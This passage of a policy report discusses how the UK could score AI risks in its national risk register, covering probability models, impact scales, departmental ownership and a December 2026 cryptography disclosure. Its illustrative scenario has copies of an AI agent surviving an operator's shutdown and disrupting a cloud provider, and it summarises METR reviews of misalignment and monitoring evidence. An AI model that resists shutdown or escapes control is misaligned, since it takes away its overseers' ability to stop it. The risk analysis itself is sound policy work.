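An owner can get more from either group by asking narrower questions. People asked "How likely is loss of control?" may simply report their general view of AI. It is better to describe one scenario, specify the country and time period, and ask for a probability at each step. The owner can also add a few questions whose answers will be known within six months, such as how many developers will report an agent breaking into somebody else's systems. The results would at least show which experts are routinely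 overconfident, although accuracy over six months does not guarantee accuracy over five years.

### Combining the steps in a risk model

In a probabilistic risk model, the assessor breaks a scenario into steps, estimates the probability of each one and calculates the chance of the whole sequence. Engineers do this for nuclear plants, where they have very few meltdowns to study but do have records of how often pumps and valves fail.

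A simple model of an AI agent that its operator can't stop might have three inputs, all invented here:

- AI agents get into outside organisations' systems 20 times in five years.
- In 1 case in 10, copies survive after the operator tries to stop them.
- In 1 of every 20 of those cases, the copies disrupt a cloud provider badly enough to cause a national emergency in the UK.

The expected number of emergencies is 20 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.1, and the chance of at least one is about 9.5%. The scenario scores 4.

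The score can fall anywhere on the scale depending on the second input, how often copies survive, which nobody has measured. If copies survive in only 1 case in 1,000, the chance falls to about 0.1% and the score is 1. If they survive half the time, the chance is 39% and the score is 5. The model is still worth building, because the owner can use it to decide which test to commission. Finding out whether copies can survive would improve the estimate far more than finding out whether there would be 15 or 25 break-ins, which would barely change it.

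The model also treats break-ins as independent, which is unlikely to be right, because if one copy can survive, others probably can too. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that copies survive every time and a 90% chance that they never do. With 20 break-ins, the chance of an emergency is about 64% in the first case and zero in the second, or 6.4% overall. The score is still 4, but one convincing demonstration that copies survive would raise the overall probability tenfold, to about 64%.

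### What a developer's evidence can support

AI companies hold much of the best evidence for such a model. Anthropic publishes more of it than a risk owner might expect, and METR's reviews show how much that evidence can establish.

In August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as low, after rating it very low in February. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

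Their best guess was that Anthropic was right. They thought so mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less because of the company's safeguards or training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that the company left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than a public reader would conclude.

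For a national register, the reason for the low rating matters more than the rating. If safeguards were keeping the risk low, its owner could expect it to stay low for as long as the company maintained them. But the risk is low because the models aren't capable enough, and it will rise as the company improves them, which is its business. The review is therefore decent evidence about the models of July 2026, but it can't support a low score for the next five years.

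METR drew a similar distinction for a different danger, AI that automates research and development. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A risk owner could use the first judgement in this year's score and the second in the assumed trend.

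Assessors also have to convert "low" into a percentage. Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" could mean a change from 0.01% to 0.1%, which would leave the UK score at 1, or from 0.5% to 4%, which would raise it from 2 to 3. And a rating for one company doesn't cover its competitors, whose agents could cause the same emergency. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, was broader but covered only four weeks.

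Outsiders often can't check the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators a great deal of access but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions. Even the people who saw everything were unsure how to interpret it, because much of the evidence had several plausible readings. The UK government is in a better position than most readers because it could use confidential evidence in the classified NSRA and publish only the score, but it would still need people who could interpret that evidence.

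### Whether to publish such uncertain figures

There is a reasonable case for publishing no likelihood at all. A dot on the matrix looks equally reliable whether it is based on a century of floods or on 34 people's opinions. Departments may use an estimate that is too low as an excuse to do nothing, while one that is too high may lead ministers to move money away from risks that officials understand much better. A published figure may also anchor the next group of experts, who will find it hard to answer 0.5% when the government has already published 10%. RAND's researchers had a mandate from Congress to assess likelihood, but after reviewing the evidence in 2024 they gave no figure for AI.

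The UK already has a way to publish uncertainty, through its confidence ratings and the lines on its matrix, and this is the best reply to the worry about false precision. The line for a digital outage crosses three of the five likelihood bands, so readers are unlikely to mistake it for a precise estimate. Publishing a range also lets outsiders challenge it. An engineer who thinks the top of the range is absurd can explain why, which she couldn't do if the likelihood were left blank.

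Leaving the figure out is still a judgement, because departments have to divide their budgets and a risk with no score will tend to get the money that a very low score would have brought. Nobody has had to defend that implied low score. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has loss-of-control scenarios in its own AI risk register, as Jarvis told Parliament, so somebody in government has presumably thought about how likely they are.

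However, the range must cover every likelihood consistent with the evidence. If an owner's evidence on surviving copies is consistent with any likelihood from 0.1% to 39%, the published line should run across all five bands.

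## Scoring impact and comparing AI with other national risks

Likelihood decides a risk's column on the matrix, and impact decides its row. For AI, impact is usually easier to score than likelihood because the scenario already specifies how many people die and how long services fail. The risk's owner then matches each kind of harm to a band. Comparing the result with other risks is harder, for example when a minister asks whether an escaped AI agent matters more than a flood.

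### Seven kinds of harm on one scale

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025) lists seven dimensions of impact:

- Human welfare: deaths, injuries and illness (including mental illness), and people who need evacuation or shelter.
- Behavioural impact: changes in how people act, and public outrage.
- Essential services: disruption to healthcare, water, energy, food, transport, education, finance, telecommunications, emergency services and government.
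- Economic damage, including lost working hours.
- Environmental damage.
- Security: effects on the police, armed forces, borders and criminal justice system.
- International impact: damage to the UK's foreign relations and influence, breaches of international law, and displacement of people.

Officials score each dimension from 0 to 5, based on the scope, scale and duration of the harm. They mainly count harm in the UK, even if the emergency begins abroad. They would therefore score a disaster at an American AI company mainly on the damage it did in the UK.

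Most dimensions have several indicators, but the 2025 edition gives thresholds only for deaths, casualties and cost. The 2020 edition gave more thresholds, and the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which draws on the academy's review of the NSRA method, reprints them. The 2020 edition used the letters A to E, which correspond to 1 to 5 here.

| Score | Deaths | Casualties | Cost | Lack of health and care services (2020) | Loss of electricity (2020) |
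|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds | 1% of the population for 6 hours | 10,000 people for over 18 hours |
| 2 | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions | 2% for 12 hours | 100,000 people for over 18 hours |
| 3 | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions | 10% for 12 hours | 300,000 consumers for over 18 hours |
| 4 | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions | 20% for 7 days | 1 million people for over 18 hours |
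| 5 | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 | Tens of billions | 40% for 30 days | Any national loss, or a regional one for over a week |

The casualty bands overlap in the original, so 17 injured people could score 1 or 2. The 2020 edition warned readers not to treat its indicators as criteria a risk must meet.

Each step up the scale means about five times as many deaths but ten times as much financial damage. Nine deaths score the same as £10 million of damage, and 1,001 deaths score the same as £10 billion. An AI failure that mainly causes financial damage therefore has to grow by a larger factor to move up a step than one that mainly kills people.

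Officials then combine the seven scores into one. The register doesn't publish the formula, but the UK Government says in its 2026 guide that the most severe consequences drive the result. UKHSA's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) uses a plain average of its own impact scores instead. The difference matters for AI because a digital emergency can stop hospitals and banks without causing pollution. In a plain average, the environmental score of zero would lower the combined score.

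### Scoring the two illustrative scenarios

The two invented scenarios, the AI-assisted attack on water companies and the AI agent that its operator can't stop, could score as follows. Many of these scores are judgements, because the published thresholds cover only some kinds of harm.

| Dimension | Attack on water companies | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Human welfare | 3: 350 people need hospital treatment. The 40 deaths alone would score 2, though one more would make it 3 | 3: the 25 deaths alone would score 2, but delayed treatment probably harms more than 80 other people |
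| Behavioural | 3: hundreds of thousands of people feel less safe | 4: millions feel less safe, because services fail across the country |
| Essential services | 4: 300,000 people lose running water and four hospitals cancel most of their work | 4: a third of hospitals go back to paper while payments and benefits also fail |
| Economy | 3: about £250 million | 4: about £1.2 billion |
| Environment | 2: sewage pollutes two rivers for about a month | 0 |
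| Security | 2: police and soldiers help to deliver water | 1: police investigate, but their own systems keep working |
| International | 1: little damage to relations with allies | 2: a dispute with the country where the developer is based |

No published threshold exists for losing water, so the water attack's score for essential services is based on a comparison with electricity. A power cut that affects 300,000 consumers for over 18 hours scores 3. In the scenario, the same number of people go without running water for up to nine days, which is 12 times as long, and another 400,000 have to boil their water. That seems enough for a 4, though an expert panel could reasonably disagree.

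These cost estimates are rough. If each of the 300,000 people lost £55 of economic output a day for nine days, the total would be about £150 million. Repairs, tankers and compensation might add £100 million. In the agent scenario, the UK economy produces roughly £8 billion a day, so losing a tenth of that for 36 hours would cost £1.2 billion. If the shutdown stopped only a twentieth of output, the cost would be £600 million and the economic score would fall to 3.

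The international scores are low partly because the indicators in 2020 covered damage to relations with allies and partners. An attack by a hostile state therefore scored almost nothing for the hostility itself.

Both columns add up to 18, so each scenario averages about 2.6, and each has a highest score of 4. But the agent does serious damage in three dimensions and the water attack in only one. One simple way to give the worst consequences more weight is to average the three highest scores. This gives 3.3 for the water attack, which plots at 3 ("moderate"), and 4 for the agent, which plots at 4 ("significant").

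The water score is fairly robust, since it stays at 3 even if the panel lowers its essential services score to 3. The agent's score would fall to 3 if the panel lowered two of its three 4s. It could rise to 5 if hospitals' backups failed, because many hospitals would then lose their records for weeks. The agent's impact line should therefore run from 3 to 5.

With the 9.5% likelihood from the earlier invented model, the agent would fall in the same cell as heavy snow, severe space weather and an outbreak of an emerging infectious disease.

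Even familiar risks can be hard to score. Officials scored the impact of losing drinking water at 1 in the 2025 edition, then raised it to 5 a year later because further analysis showed much greater effects on essential services than they had expected. They know far more about water supply than about AI agents, so a risk owner shouldn't expect the first AI score to last.

### Where the top band stops

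The top band for deaths begins at 1,001 and has no upper limit. Suppose one risk has a 10% chance of killing 1,001 people, and another has a 2% chance of killing ten million. Both score 5 for impact, but the first scores 4 for likelihood and the second scores 3. The matrix therefore ranks the first risk higher, although its expected number of deaths (probability times deaths) is about 100 and the second's is 200,000.

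This already happens in the real register. On the 2026 matrix, the loss of drinking water is in the same cell as a pandemic, which could kill up to 840,000 people in the 2025 scenario. The scale can't separate them because both exceed its maximum.

This hardly matters for most risks, since few industrial accidents could kill many thousands of people. It matters much more for AI, because many of the specialists most worried about it fear extreme outcomes. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues considered catastrophes that could involve more than a million deaths, about a thousand times the UK's threshold for an impact score of 5.

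The ceiling also hides progress. The dot wouldn't move if the government found a way to limit a ten-million-death catastrophe to ten thousand deaths.

The case for the ceiling is that the matrix was built to guide planning. The earlier NSRA guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry grouped risks by colour. Red risks would probably need their own plans, while generic plans could cover the consequences of many others. A risk that could kill 1,001 people and one that could kill ten million would both deserve a specific plan, so distinguishing between them adds little when deciding which risks need one. But a minister deciding which plan to fund first needs to know the difference.

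Any fixed threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. The top band in UKHSA's assessment begins at 5,001 deaths, so an outbreak that killed 1,500 people would score 5 for deaths on the national scale and 4 on UKHSA's. When both documents cover the same risk, UKHSA uses the national register's scenario, but it acknowledges that the final impact scores differ slightly.

### Harms that build up slowly

Some of the harm expected from AI has no starting date. The Cabinet Office's *2019 National Security Risk Assessment* (2019) had this problem with organised crime, which harms the country every day rather than in a single event. Officials scored it as a significant increase in activity, and guidance from that period told risk owners to specify the period of the increase.

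The same forecast can get different scores depending on the period assessed. Suppose AI eliminates 60,000 jobs at the start of each year for five years, nobody who loses one finds another, and each lost job costs the economy £15,000 a year. The loss is £900 million in the first year, which scores 3, and £4.5 billion in the fifth year, which scores 4. The total over all five years is £13.5 billion, which scores 5.

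The forecast would also look worse than the full effect of AI on work, because the earlier guidance told officials not to consider the opportunities a risk might bring, so they would leave out jobs that AI created. Ignoring opportunities makes sense for a flood, but it is strange for a technology that the government is also encouraging people to adopt.

A slow loss of trust is even harder to score. The published indicators count people who feel more vulnerable, but someone who has gradually stopped believing the news may not feel vulnerable. The loss would also score 0 in several dimensions, and according to the guidance, a risk with several zeros is unlikely to have enough impact to be included.

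Lost trust is easier to measure through its effects on an emergency. Suppose officials tell 10,000 people to leave before a flood, and 500 stay behind. If years of convincing fakes have made people doubt official messages, perhaps 1,500 would stay. The owner of the flood risk can estimate how many more people would need rescuing and add them to the flood's impact. This captures only part of the harm, but emergency planners can do something about that part.

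### Ten risks with a common cause

The matrix can also be misleading even when every score on it is right. Suppose ten different cyber attacks each have a 10% chance of happening in the next two years. If they are independent, the chance that five or more happen is about 0.16%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that hackers get hold of a much better AI tool. If they do, each attack becomes 55% likely. If they don't, each is 5% likely. The overall chance of any one attack is still 10%:

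(0.10 × 0.55) + (0.90 × 0.05) = 0.10

So every entry in the register is unchanged. But if the tool appears, the chance of five or more attacks is about 74%, which makes the overall chance about 7.4%.

| | Independent attacks | Attacks with a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood shown for each entry | 10% | 10% |
| Average number of attacks that happen | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that none happens | 35% | 54% |
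| Chance that five or more happen | 0.16% | 7.4% |

When risks tend to arrive together, a very bad two years is about 45 times as likely, but a quiet two years is also more likely, at 54% instead of 35%. If nothing happened for two years, officials might conclude that they had overestimated the danger, even though a quiet period is what they should expect from such risks.

The NSRA's method scores only single events. Owners must also identify linked risks, which share a cause or set each other off, and compound risks, where one emergency makes an unrelated one much worse. Attacks on a hospital and a water company that used the same AI tool would be linked. A cloud outage during a cold spell would be a compound risk, because hospitals would already be full. But according to the earlier guidance, officials did not score the combination separately.

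The same gap affects planning. The Cabinet Office sets the number of casualties the country should prepare for by taking the highest figure from any single scenario. In its example, a flood causes 1,000 casualties, a terrorist attack 400, an industrial accident 200 and a riot 50, so the planning figure is 1,000, although all four together would cause 1,650. Planning for the highest single figure is rarely a problem when emergencies are unrelated, but it could be if AI made several attacks easier at the same time.

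Separate entries can also understate the likelihood of a whole class of risks. The Cabinet Office gives the example of foot and mouth disease, which may be unlikely even though an outbreak of some exotic animal disease is much more likely. Similarly, if ten AI malfunctions each had an independent 2% chance of causing a national emergency, each would score 3 for likelihood, but the chance of at least one emergency would be about 18%, which scores 4.

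### Cox's criticism and the government's reply

Louis Anthony Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, studied the mathematics of these charts and described four weaknesses.

The first is poor resolution. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases fewer than 10%. It may also give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, as the UK's matrix does with a pandemic and the loss of drinking water.

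Matrices can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox's work about two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both arguably get the highest frequency rating, so the weekly leak gets the higher overall score, even though the hourly one adds up to about 52 pounds a week. The top frequency rating doesn't separate hourly spills from weekly ones, just as the UK's likelihood scale doesn't separate likelihoods above 25%.

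The worst errors occur when more severe risks are less likely. Suppose one risk has a 6% chance of killing 210 people and another has a 4% chance of killing 900. Both score 4 for impact, and the first scores higher for likelihood, even though its expected death toll is about 13 and the second's is 36. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in these conditions because they can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. In a passage quoted by Wolters Kluwer, he also wrote that matrices can be very useful when likelihood and severity rise together, but that the opposite pattern may be common in practice. A national register is quite exposed to this problem because it deliberately includes both rare disasters and frequent disruptions.

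Cox's other two objections are that matrix categories can't support an efficient allocation of money, and that the inputs depend on subjective judgement, so two people may give the same risk opposite ratings. The agent's economic score is a mild example of the second, because it depended on whether the shutdown stopped a tenth or a twentieth of the economy.

The government largely accepts the point about money. In the 2019 assessment, the Cabinet Office asked readers to focus more on the planning that follows from a risk than on its place on the matrix, and said that a risk's position or colour alone should not decide strategy. The UK government's earlier *Factsheet 2 National Security Risk Assessment* explained that a higher priority doesn't automatically mean more money, because some capabilities cost more than others and some are already well funded.

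A spending decision depends on how much harm each extra pound would prevent, which the risk matrix was never meant to show. Suppose one risk has an expected cost of £100 million, and spending £10 million would reduce that cost by 5%. A second risk has an expected cost of £20 million, and the same spending would halve it. The money would prevent £5 million of harm in the first case and £10 million in the second, so it should go to the smaller risk.

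But the government also uses the assessment to set priorities. The factsheet says that risks in the top band drive the prioritisation of capabilities, and the 2026 guide lists the country's "most significant risks" based on likelihood and impact. People will treat such a list as a ranking. Cox's criticism therefore still applies whenever an official uses a dot's position to argue that AI should have lower or higher priority than another risk.

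### Ways to improve the comparison

UKHSA draws arrows on its matrices to show its confidence in each score. High confidence gets no arrow, moderate confidence an arrow across one band, and low confidence an arrow across two. The lines in the national register similarly show uncertainty. For an AI agent, those lines might cover most of the chart, and ministers would then know that they need better evidence before ranking it against a flood.

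**Extra top bands.** Adding three bands to the top of the scale would solve most of the ceiling problem. If each covered ten times as many deaths as the last, band 5 would end at 10,000, band 6 at 100,000, band 7 at a million and band 8 at ten million. The pandemic scenario would score 7, and the ten-million-death risk would score 8. Owners of AI risks would have to say whether a catastrophe might kill thousands or millions, often with little evidence. But the current scale lets them avoid the question, and a range across several bands would at least show the disagreement.

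**Linked scenarios.** Officials could also score a few combinations as single events. UKHSA already does this for a bad winter, in which flu, norovirus and other seasonal illnesses put pressure on the health service together. In an AI scenario, hackers might use one new tool against water companies, hospitals and the police in the same week. Scoring these events together would mainly help officials find resources that several plans rely on. If five plans each assume they can use 60 of the country's 100 suitable engineers, each plan works alone, but together they need 300. There are too many combinations to score them all, so officials should choose those in which the events would require the same people or equipment.

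**Network maps.** A map of dependencies can help in choosing which failures need a linked scenario. Risk owners draw each risk or service as a point and add arrows to show what would fail next. If the arrows to hospitals, banks and councils all start at one cloud provider, its failure deserves a linked scenario. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* has already mapped some of AI's links this way. The Royal Academy of Engineering says that people from different organisations can make such a map in a workshop without specialist modelling, although the links are very hard to quantify. In the ten-attack example, a map could show that all ten entries depend on the same tool, but it couldn't be used to calculate the 7.4%.

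The academy also proposed a more radical change, which was to replace likelihood on the matrix with preparedness. Officials would assess a range of scenarios for each risk, then compare the possible harm with the country's ability to prevent it, respond to it and recover from it. They would work first on risks with high impact and low preparedness. The academy tried the idea on flooding with a group that included the Environment Agency.

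This would suit AI in one respect, because it is much easier to find out whether a hospital can work on paper for five days than to estimate the chance that copies of an AI agent survive a shutdown. But without likelihood, almost any scenario could be ranked at the top of the list if it were terrible enough. The academy accepted that likelihood remains useful, particularly for natural hazards and for emergencies where the country couldn't build up its response quickly. Adding a second chart would be safer than replacing the existing one, and it would give ministers something to act on while experts disagree about likelihood.

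## Who owns AI risk in government, and what happens when it is kept apart

AI failures can spread across departmental boundaries. In the illustrative scenario about an AI agent, a failure that starts with a foreign developer shuts down a cloud provider and kills people in hospitals. The UK gives each risk to one lead department, but no single department is responsible for the developer, the cloud provider and the hospitals.

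The Cabinet Office says this model provides "a clear line of accountability", which is a good reason to use it for most risks. With AI, though, the people who understand the danger mostly work in different departments from those who would deal with the damage.

### Who does what in the UK

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) keeps the government's AI risk register. In autumn 2023 it set up the Central AI Risk Function, a team of policymakers and AI experts that identifies, assesses and prepares for AI risks, as the minister Lord Vallance told Parliament in December 2024. According to an earlier answer by Saqib Bhatti, then a DSIT minister, the team also identifies an owner for each risk elsewhere in government, while DSIT handles measures that cut across many risks. The health department should therefore own any hospital risk on the AI register, provided it agrees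 to.

The team also depends on what other departments tell it. The Government Digital Service's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* "encourages" departments to keep a central log of AI risks and share it with the team, but does not require them to. The team probably most needs to hear from the departments that keep the worst logs.

In 2024 DSIT said it would begin publishing the register that spring. When Jarvis confirmed in February 2026 that the register included loss-of-control scenarios, he didn't mention a public version. Without one, outsiders can't compare its scenarios with those in the national register.

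The AI Security Institute, part of DSIT, does the technical work. It tests leading AI systems before and after release, and researches how to stop misuse and keep AI under human control. But GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that evaluations tend to lag behind the use of new systems. Peter Wallich, a research manager at the institute, warned there that small gaps don't look like a problem until they accumulate.

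| Body | What it contributes | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| DSIT | The AI risk register; responsibility for telecoms and data centres | Responsibility for hospitals, water or energy |
| AI Security Institute | Tests of AI models; research on safeguards and control | A role in running essential services |
| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Assessments of cyber threats; technical advice | Control of the systems it advises on |
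| COBR Directorate, in the Cabinet Office | Coordination of planning and crisis response across government | Its own means of testing AI models |
| Environment department (Defra) | Knowledge of water companies and their weak points | First-hand knowledge of new AI models |
| Health department (DHSC) | Knowledge of how hospitals cope when systems fail | The same |
| Energy department (DESNZ) | Knowledge of the power and gas networks | The same |

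Some of these bodies already work together closely. In June 2026 the energy department published a four-year cyber security strategy with the NCSC, the energy regulator and the company that operates the electricity system. The Cabinet Office's summary of the strategy doesn't mention AI, but an AI-assisted attack on a power company is still a cyber attack, so the same people would deal with it.

Loss of control has no obvious equivalent. The Cabinet Office had pointed Parliament to DSIT's register, but DSIT also had to say what mechanisms coordinated preparations across government. In reply, Narayan cited two research efforts, which are useful but don't coordinate those preparations. The AI Security Institute was studying whether models could evade human control and whether they were inclined to misbehave, and a research consortium was distributing up to £27 million for work on the problem.

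Ministers often answer parliamentary questions narrowly, so the reply doesn't prove that no arrangements exist. The COBR Directorate would presumably take charge, since it coordinates the response to every other large emergency. But it would be poorly placed to do so if the only loss-of-control scenarios were in another department's register.

### How siloing happens

Siloing means assessing or planning for a risk in one part of government without links to the bodies that would face its consequences. A separate AI team isn't siloed if it has those links.

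- **Nobody shares the scenarios.** The AI team assumes that hospitals can work on paper for a week. The health department assumes that cloud services will return within a day. Either could find out that the other was wrong by asking, but neither knows that the other has made an assumption.
- **The specialists can't act on what they find.** Researchers at the AI Security Institute might discover that copies of an agent can survive a shutdown. They couldn't order a hospital to disconnect from the network, so their discovery is only useful if it reaches someone with the power to do so.
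- **Planners can't interpret the evidence.** Suppose the AI team reports that a model went outside the limits of its test in 9 of 43 runs. A hospital planner would have no idea whether to hire more night staff or ignore it.
- **The scales don't match.** If the AI team calls a risk "severe" and the national register scores a flood at 4, a minister can't tell which is worse.
- **The harm falls on a department that never assessed the cause.** In the agent scenario, about 25 people die because a test or treatment came too late. The health department would have to prevent those deaths, although it knows little about AI agents and may not have seen the scenario.

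The last problem also distorts spending. Suppose the health department could prevent half of those deaths by spending £5 million on paper systems and training. DSIT has no reason to pay for these from its own budget, and the health department doesn't know it needs to.

### What the Covid-19 Inquiry found

Covid-19 is the best-documented British case of an emergency that was too big for its lead department. The Department of Health and Social Care was responsible for pandemic preparedness in England, but the response also involved schools, borders, policing and jobs. According to a summary by NHS Providers (2024), which represents NHS trusts, the Covid-19 Inquiry found that a single department had limited ability to coordinate and direct policy across government, and called the lead-department model "fundamentally unsuited" to whole-system emergencies. Michael Gove, a former Cabinet Office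 minister, told the Inquiry that the government had asked too much of the health department early on, as reported in Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) recommended abolishing the lead-department model for these emergencies and having the Cabinet Office lead the preparations. It also recommended a single ministerial committee and a single group of senior officials in each of the UK's governments, with far fewer bodies beneath them. The report takes nearly 30 pages to describe the arrangements in the four nations, which suggests how complicated they were.

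The government kept lead departments but strengthened the Cabinet Office's role in the largest emergencies. In 2025 it also merged the teams for long-term resilience and short-term crisis management to form the COBR Directorate. This should help with AI, because the people who would manage an AI crisis now work alongside the people who plan for one.

In some ways, divided responsibility is a bigger problem for AI than it was for Covid-19. The health department at least oversaw the hospitals that took much of the early strain. DSIT oversees telecoms and data centres, but most of the people who would suffer from a failure there depend on services that other departments are responsible for. There might also be much less time to decide who is in charge. Officials had weeks of warning from abroad before Covid-19 overwhelmed British hospitals, while a cloud shutdown could affect hospitals, banks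 and councils within the same hour.

But the comparison doesn't justify moving every AI risk to the Cabinet Office. If a faulty model prioritised the wrong emergency patients, the health department should lead, because it could tell hospitals what to do and find the patients who had been harmed. The Inquiry's criticism applies to emergencies that cut across government, such as the agent scenario.

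Covid-19 also suggests that putting a risk in the national register is not enough. The register already included an influenza scenario, and sharing it widely only spread the mistake of planning around influenza. A badly chosen AI scenario could mislead planners in the same way, so integrating AI risk works only if specialists can challenge the scenario and officials are willing to change it.

### Whether specialists should assess AI separately

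The best argument for a specialist assessment is that AI is hard to understand and experts disagree about its risks. Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023), in *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, contrasted AI with climate science, where most experts agree on the most important risks. They warned that confusion about AI's risks could delay useful policies and let the loudest voices, often from industry, set the agenda. An official who owns the water risk can't be expected to settle these disagreements alone.

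They also argued that if general-purpose AI kept advancing quickly, it might be impossible to predict every risk by looking at one sector at a time, so some precautions would have to be taken while companies were still developing the models. A health department has no reason to study how a company trains a general-purpose model, so another part of government should do it.

One objection is that specialists who assess only AI could be excellent at judging how an incident would start but very poor at judging the harm it would do. A machine learning researcher, for example, may have no idea how long a dialysis unit can manage without running water.

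A central team would still be useful for sharing AI specialists. Suppose 30 risk owners each need a specialist for one day a week. Together they need six full-time people, but none has enough work for a full-time hire. A central team could hire all six and lend them to the owners, who would remain responsible for their own risks.

Specialists can update their judgement as soon as they test a new model, but a national assessment takes longer because it has to go through risk owners and expert panels. The Cabinet Office now updates the NSRA on a rolling basis, which shortens the delay but doesn't remove it. But hospitals and water companies can't change their plans every time a developer releases a model. It would make sense to let specialists update their assessment as often as they like, and to agree in advance which changes are large enough for risk owners to revise their scenarios.

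**Secrecy.** A developer might show an unreleased model to ten cleared specialists but not to officials in every department, because a dangerous weakness is more likely to leak as more people learn about it. But planners rarely need to know how to exploit the weakness. They need to know its consequences, such as that a login system may stop being trustworthy next year. The NSRA is also classified, so it can already hold sensitive information of this kind.

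The House of Lords Library says that experts have found theoretical pathways to loss of control over AI, but that its likelihood and impact remain uncertain. Even if the national assessment sets this risk aside, a specialist team can keep studying it and commission tests that would provide better evidence. Planners can prepare in the meantime, because a threat with no precedent can still have familiar consequences.

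The strongest reason to plan for AI risks together with other risks is that an AI team planning alone may assign its response to the same engineers the water and energy departments are counting on.

Integrating AI into the register's other entries can also obscure it. If 40 risk owners each add "AI may increase this risk" to their entries, every department can say it has considered AI, even though none has changed its plans.

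The central team could prevent this by giving every owner the same written assumptions about AI, such as how much faster attackers will be able to work in two years. Owners would apply them to their own risks and report any change in their scores or plans. If the assumptions changed, owners would revise all the affected entries at the same time. A mistake in the assumptions would also spread to every entry, as the influenza scenario's did, so the team should give a range and make it easy for owners to object.

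### A health assessment that borrows the national method

UKHSA has already built something similar for health. Its first Health Security Risk Assessment, the 2025 edition, came out on 11 June 2026. UKHSA says nobody had previously compared the whole range of risks the agency needs to consider. The assessment covers 22 of them.

The most useful feature for AI risk assessment is that UKHSA reuses the national scenarios and likelihood bands. A hospital planner can therefore read both documents without preparing for two versions of the same pandemic.

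UKHSA's impact scale differs from the national one, which is inconvenient but not a serious problem if people can convert between them. UKHSA publishes some of its thresholds, so readers can compare the two. For 9 to 5,000 deaths, UKHSA's score is one lower than the national score, and the bands for economic cost are the same.

UKHSA's analysts also separate the drivers of each risk from their assumptions about how those drivers will behave over five years. An AI team could do the same. One driver would be the length of the tasks models can complete, and an assumption might be that this length keeps doubling every five months. A water official who disagreed could then challenge that assumption without arguing about AI in general.

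Copying the model has a serious drawback, because an AI team might leave out loss of control, which is one of the main reasons for having a specialist assessment. The team would be following the same rule as UKHSA, which left out "Disease X" because it didn't think its method was suitable for an entirely hypothetical threat. UKHSA expects such a disease to resemble one of its existing scenarios, though it accepts that this isn't guaranteed. The national register's general pandemic scenario makes the omission tolerable for the health system, but the published register has no general AI scenario.

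UKHSA also has an established readership, which the AI Security Institute lacks. Local public health teams and NHS bodies already work with UKHSA, and the assessment names them among its intended users. Someone would have to build a similar readership for an AI assessment, even if it were equally good.

### How one finding reached several governments

In December 2026, several governments had to deal with mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, which researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies wrote that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when (Anthropic, 2026). They didn't publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

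The public learned about it in a confusing order. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published different research on a theoretical attack against the newer standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. On Wednesday the NSA (2026), the US agency responsible for protecting the government's most sensitive networks, warned of a "significant threat" to cryptography and told the operators of those networks to move to the newer standards faster. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting systems in current use, but it did not say what the discoveries were. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on the same day the NSA and two other US bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

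*Confused by warnings?* (Kobie, 2026) presented this as a disagreement between the NSA and the rest of the government, although the NSA had signed both statements. The statements are compatible, because adversaries already collect encrypted information in the hope of reading it later, so a weakness can be serious long before anyone can use it. But if specialist journalists struggled to reconcile the two, a hospital manager was unlikely to succeed.

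Britain's NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the finding was new, valid and unrelated to Anthropic's paper. He didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it. He wouldn't name the algorithms, and referred questions about who had found the weakness to the NSA. The Prime Minister's office also agreed with the American assessment, according to *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026).

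According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), by Saturday the companies and the US government were coordinating their public statements, and Jay Clayton, who leads the US task force on AI, issued one of his own. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published *Advances in artificial intelligence reinforce the need to prepare* (2026) the same day, advising organisations to put an executive in charge of the change, list where they use vulnerable encryption and ask suppliers when updates will be ready.

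The link between the intelligence agencies seems to have worked well, since the NCSC could confirm the discovery to the British public only a day after the American warning. More worryingly, the information came through Washington, although Britain has its own institute for testing advanced AI. The institute may have known too, and the companies may have had good reasons to tell as few people as possible. Still, an arrangement that depends on another government passing on the news may work less well when the two governments disagree.

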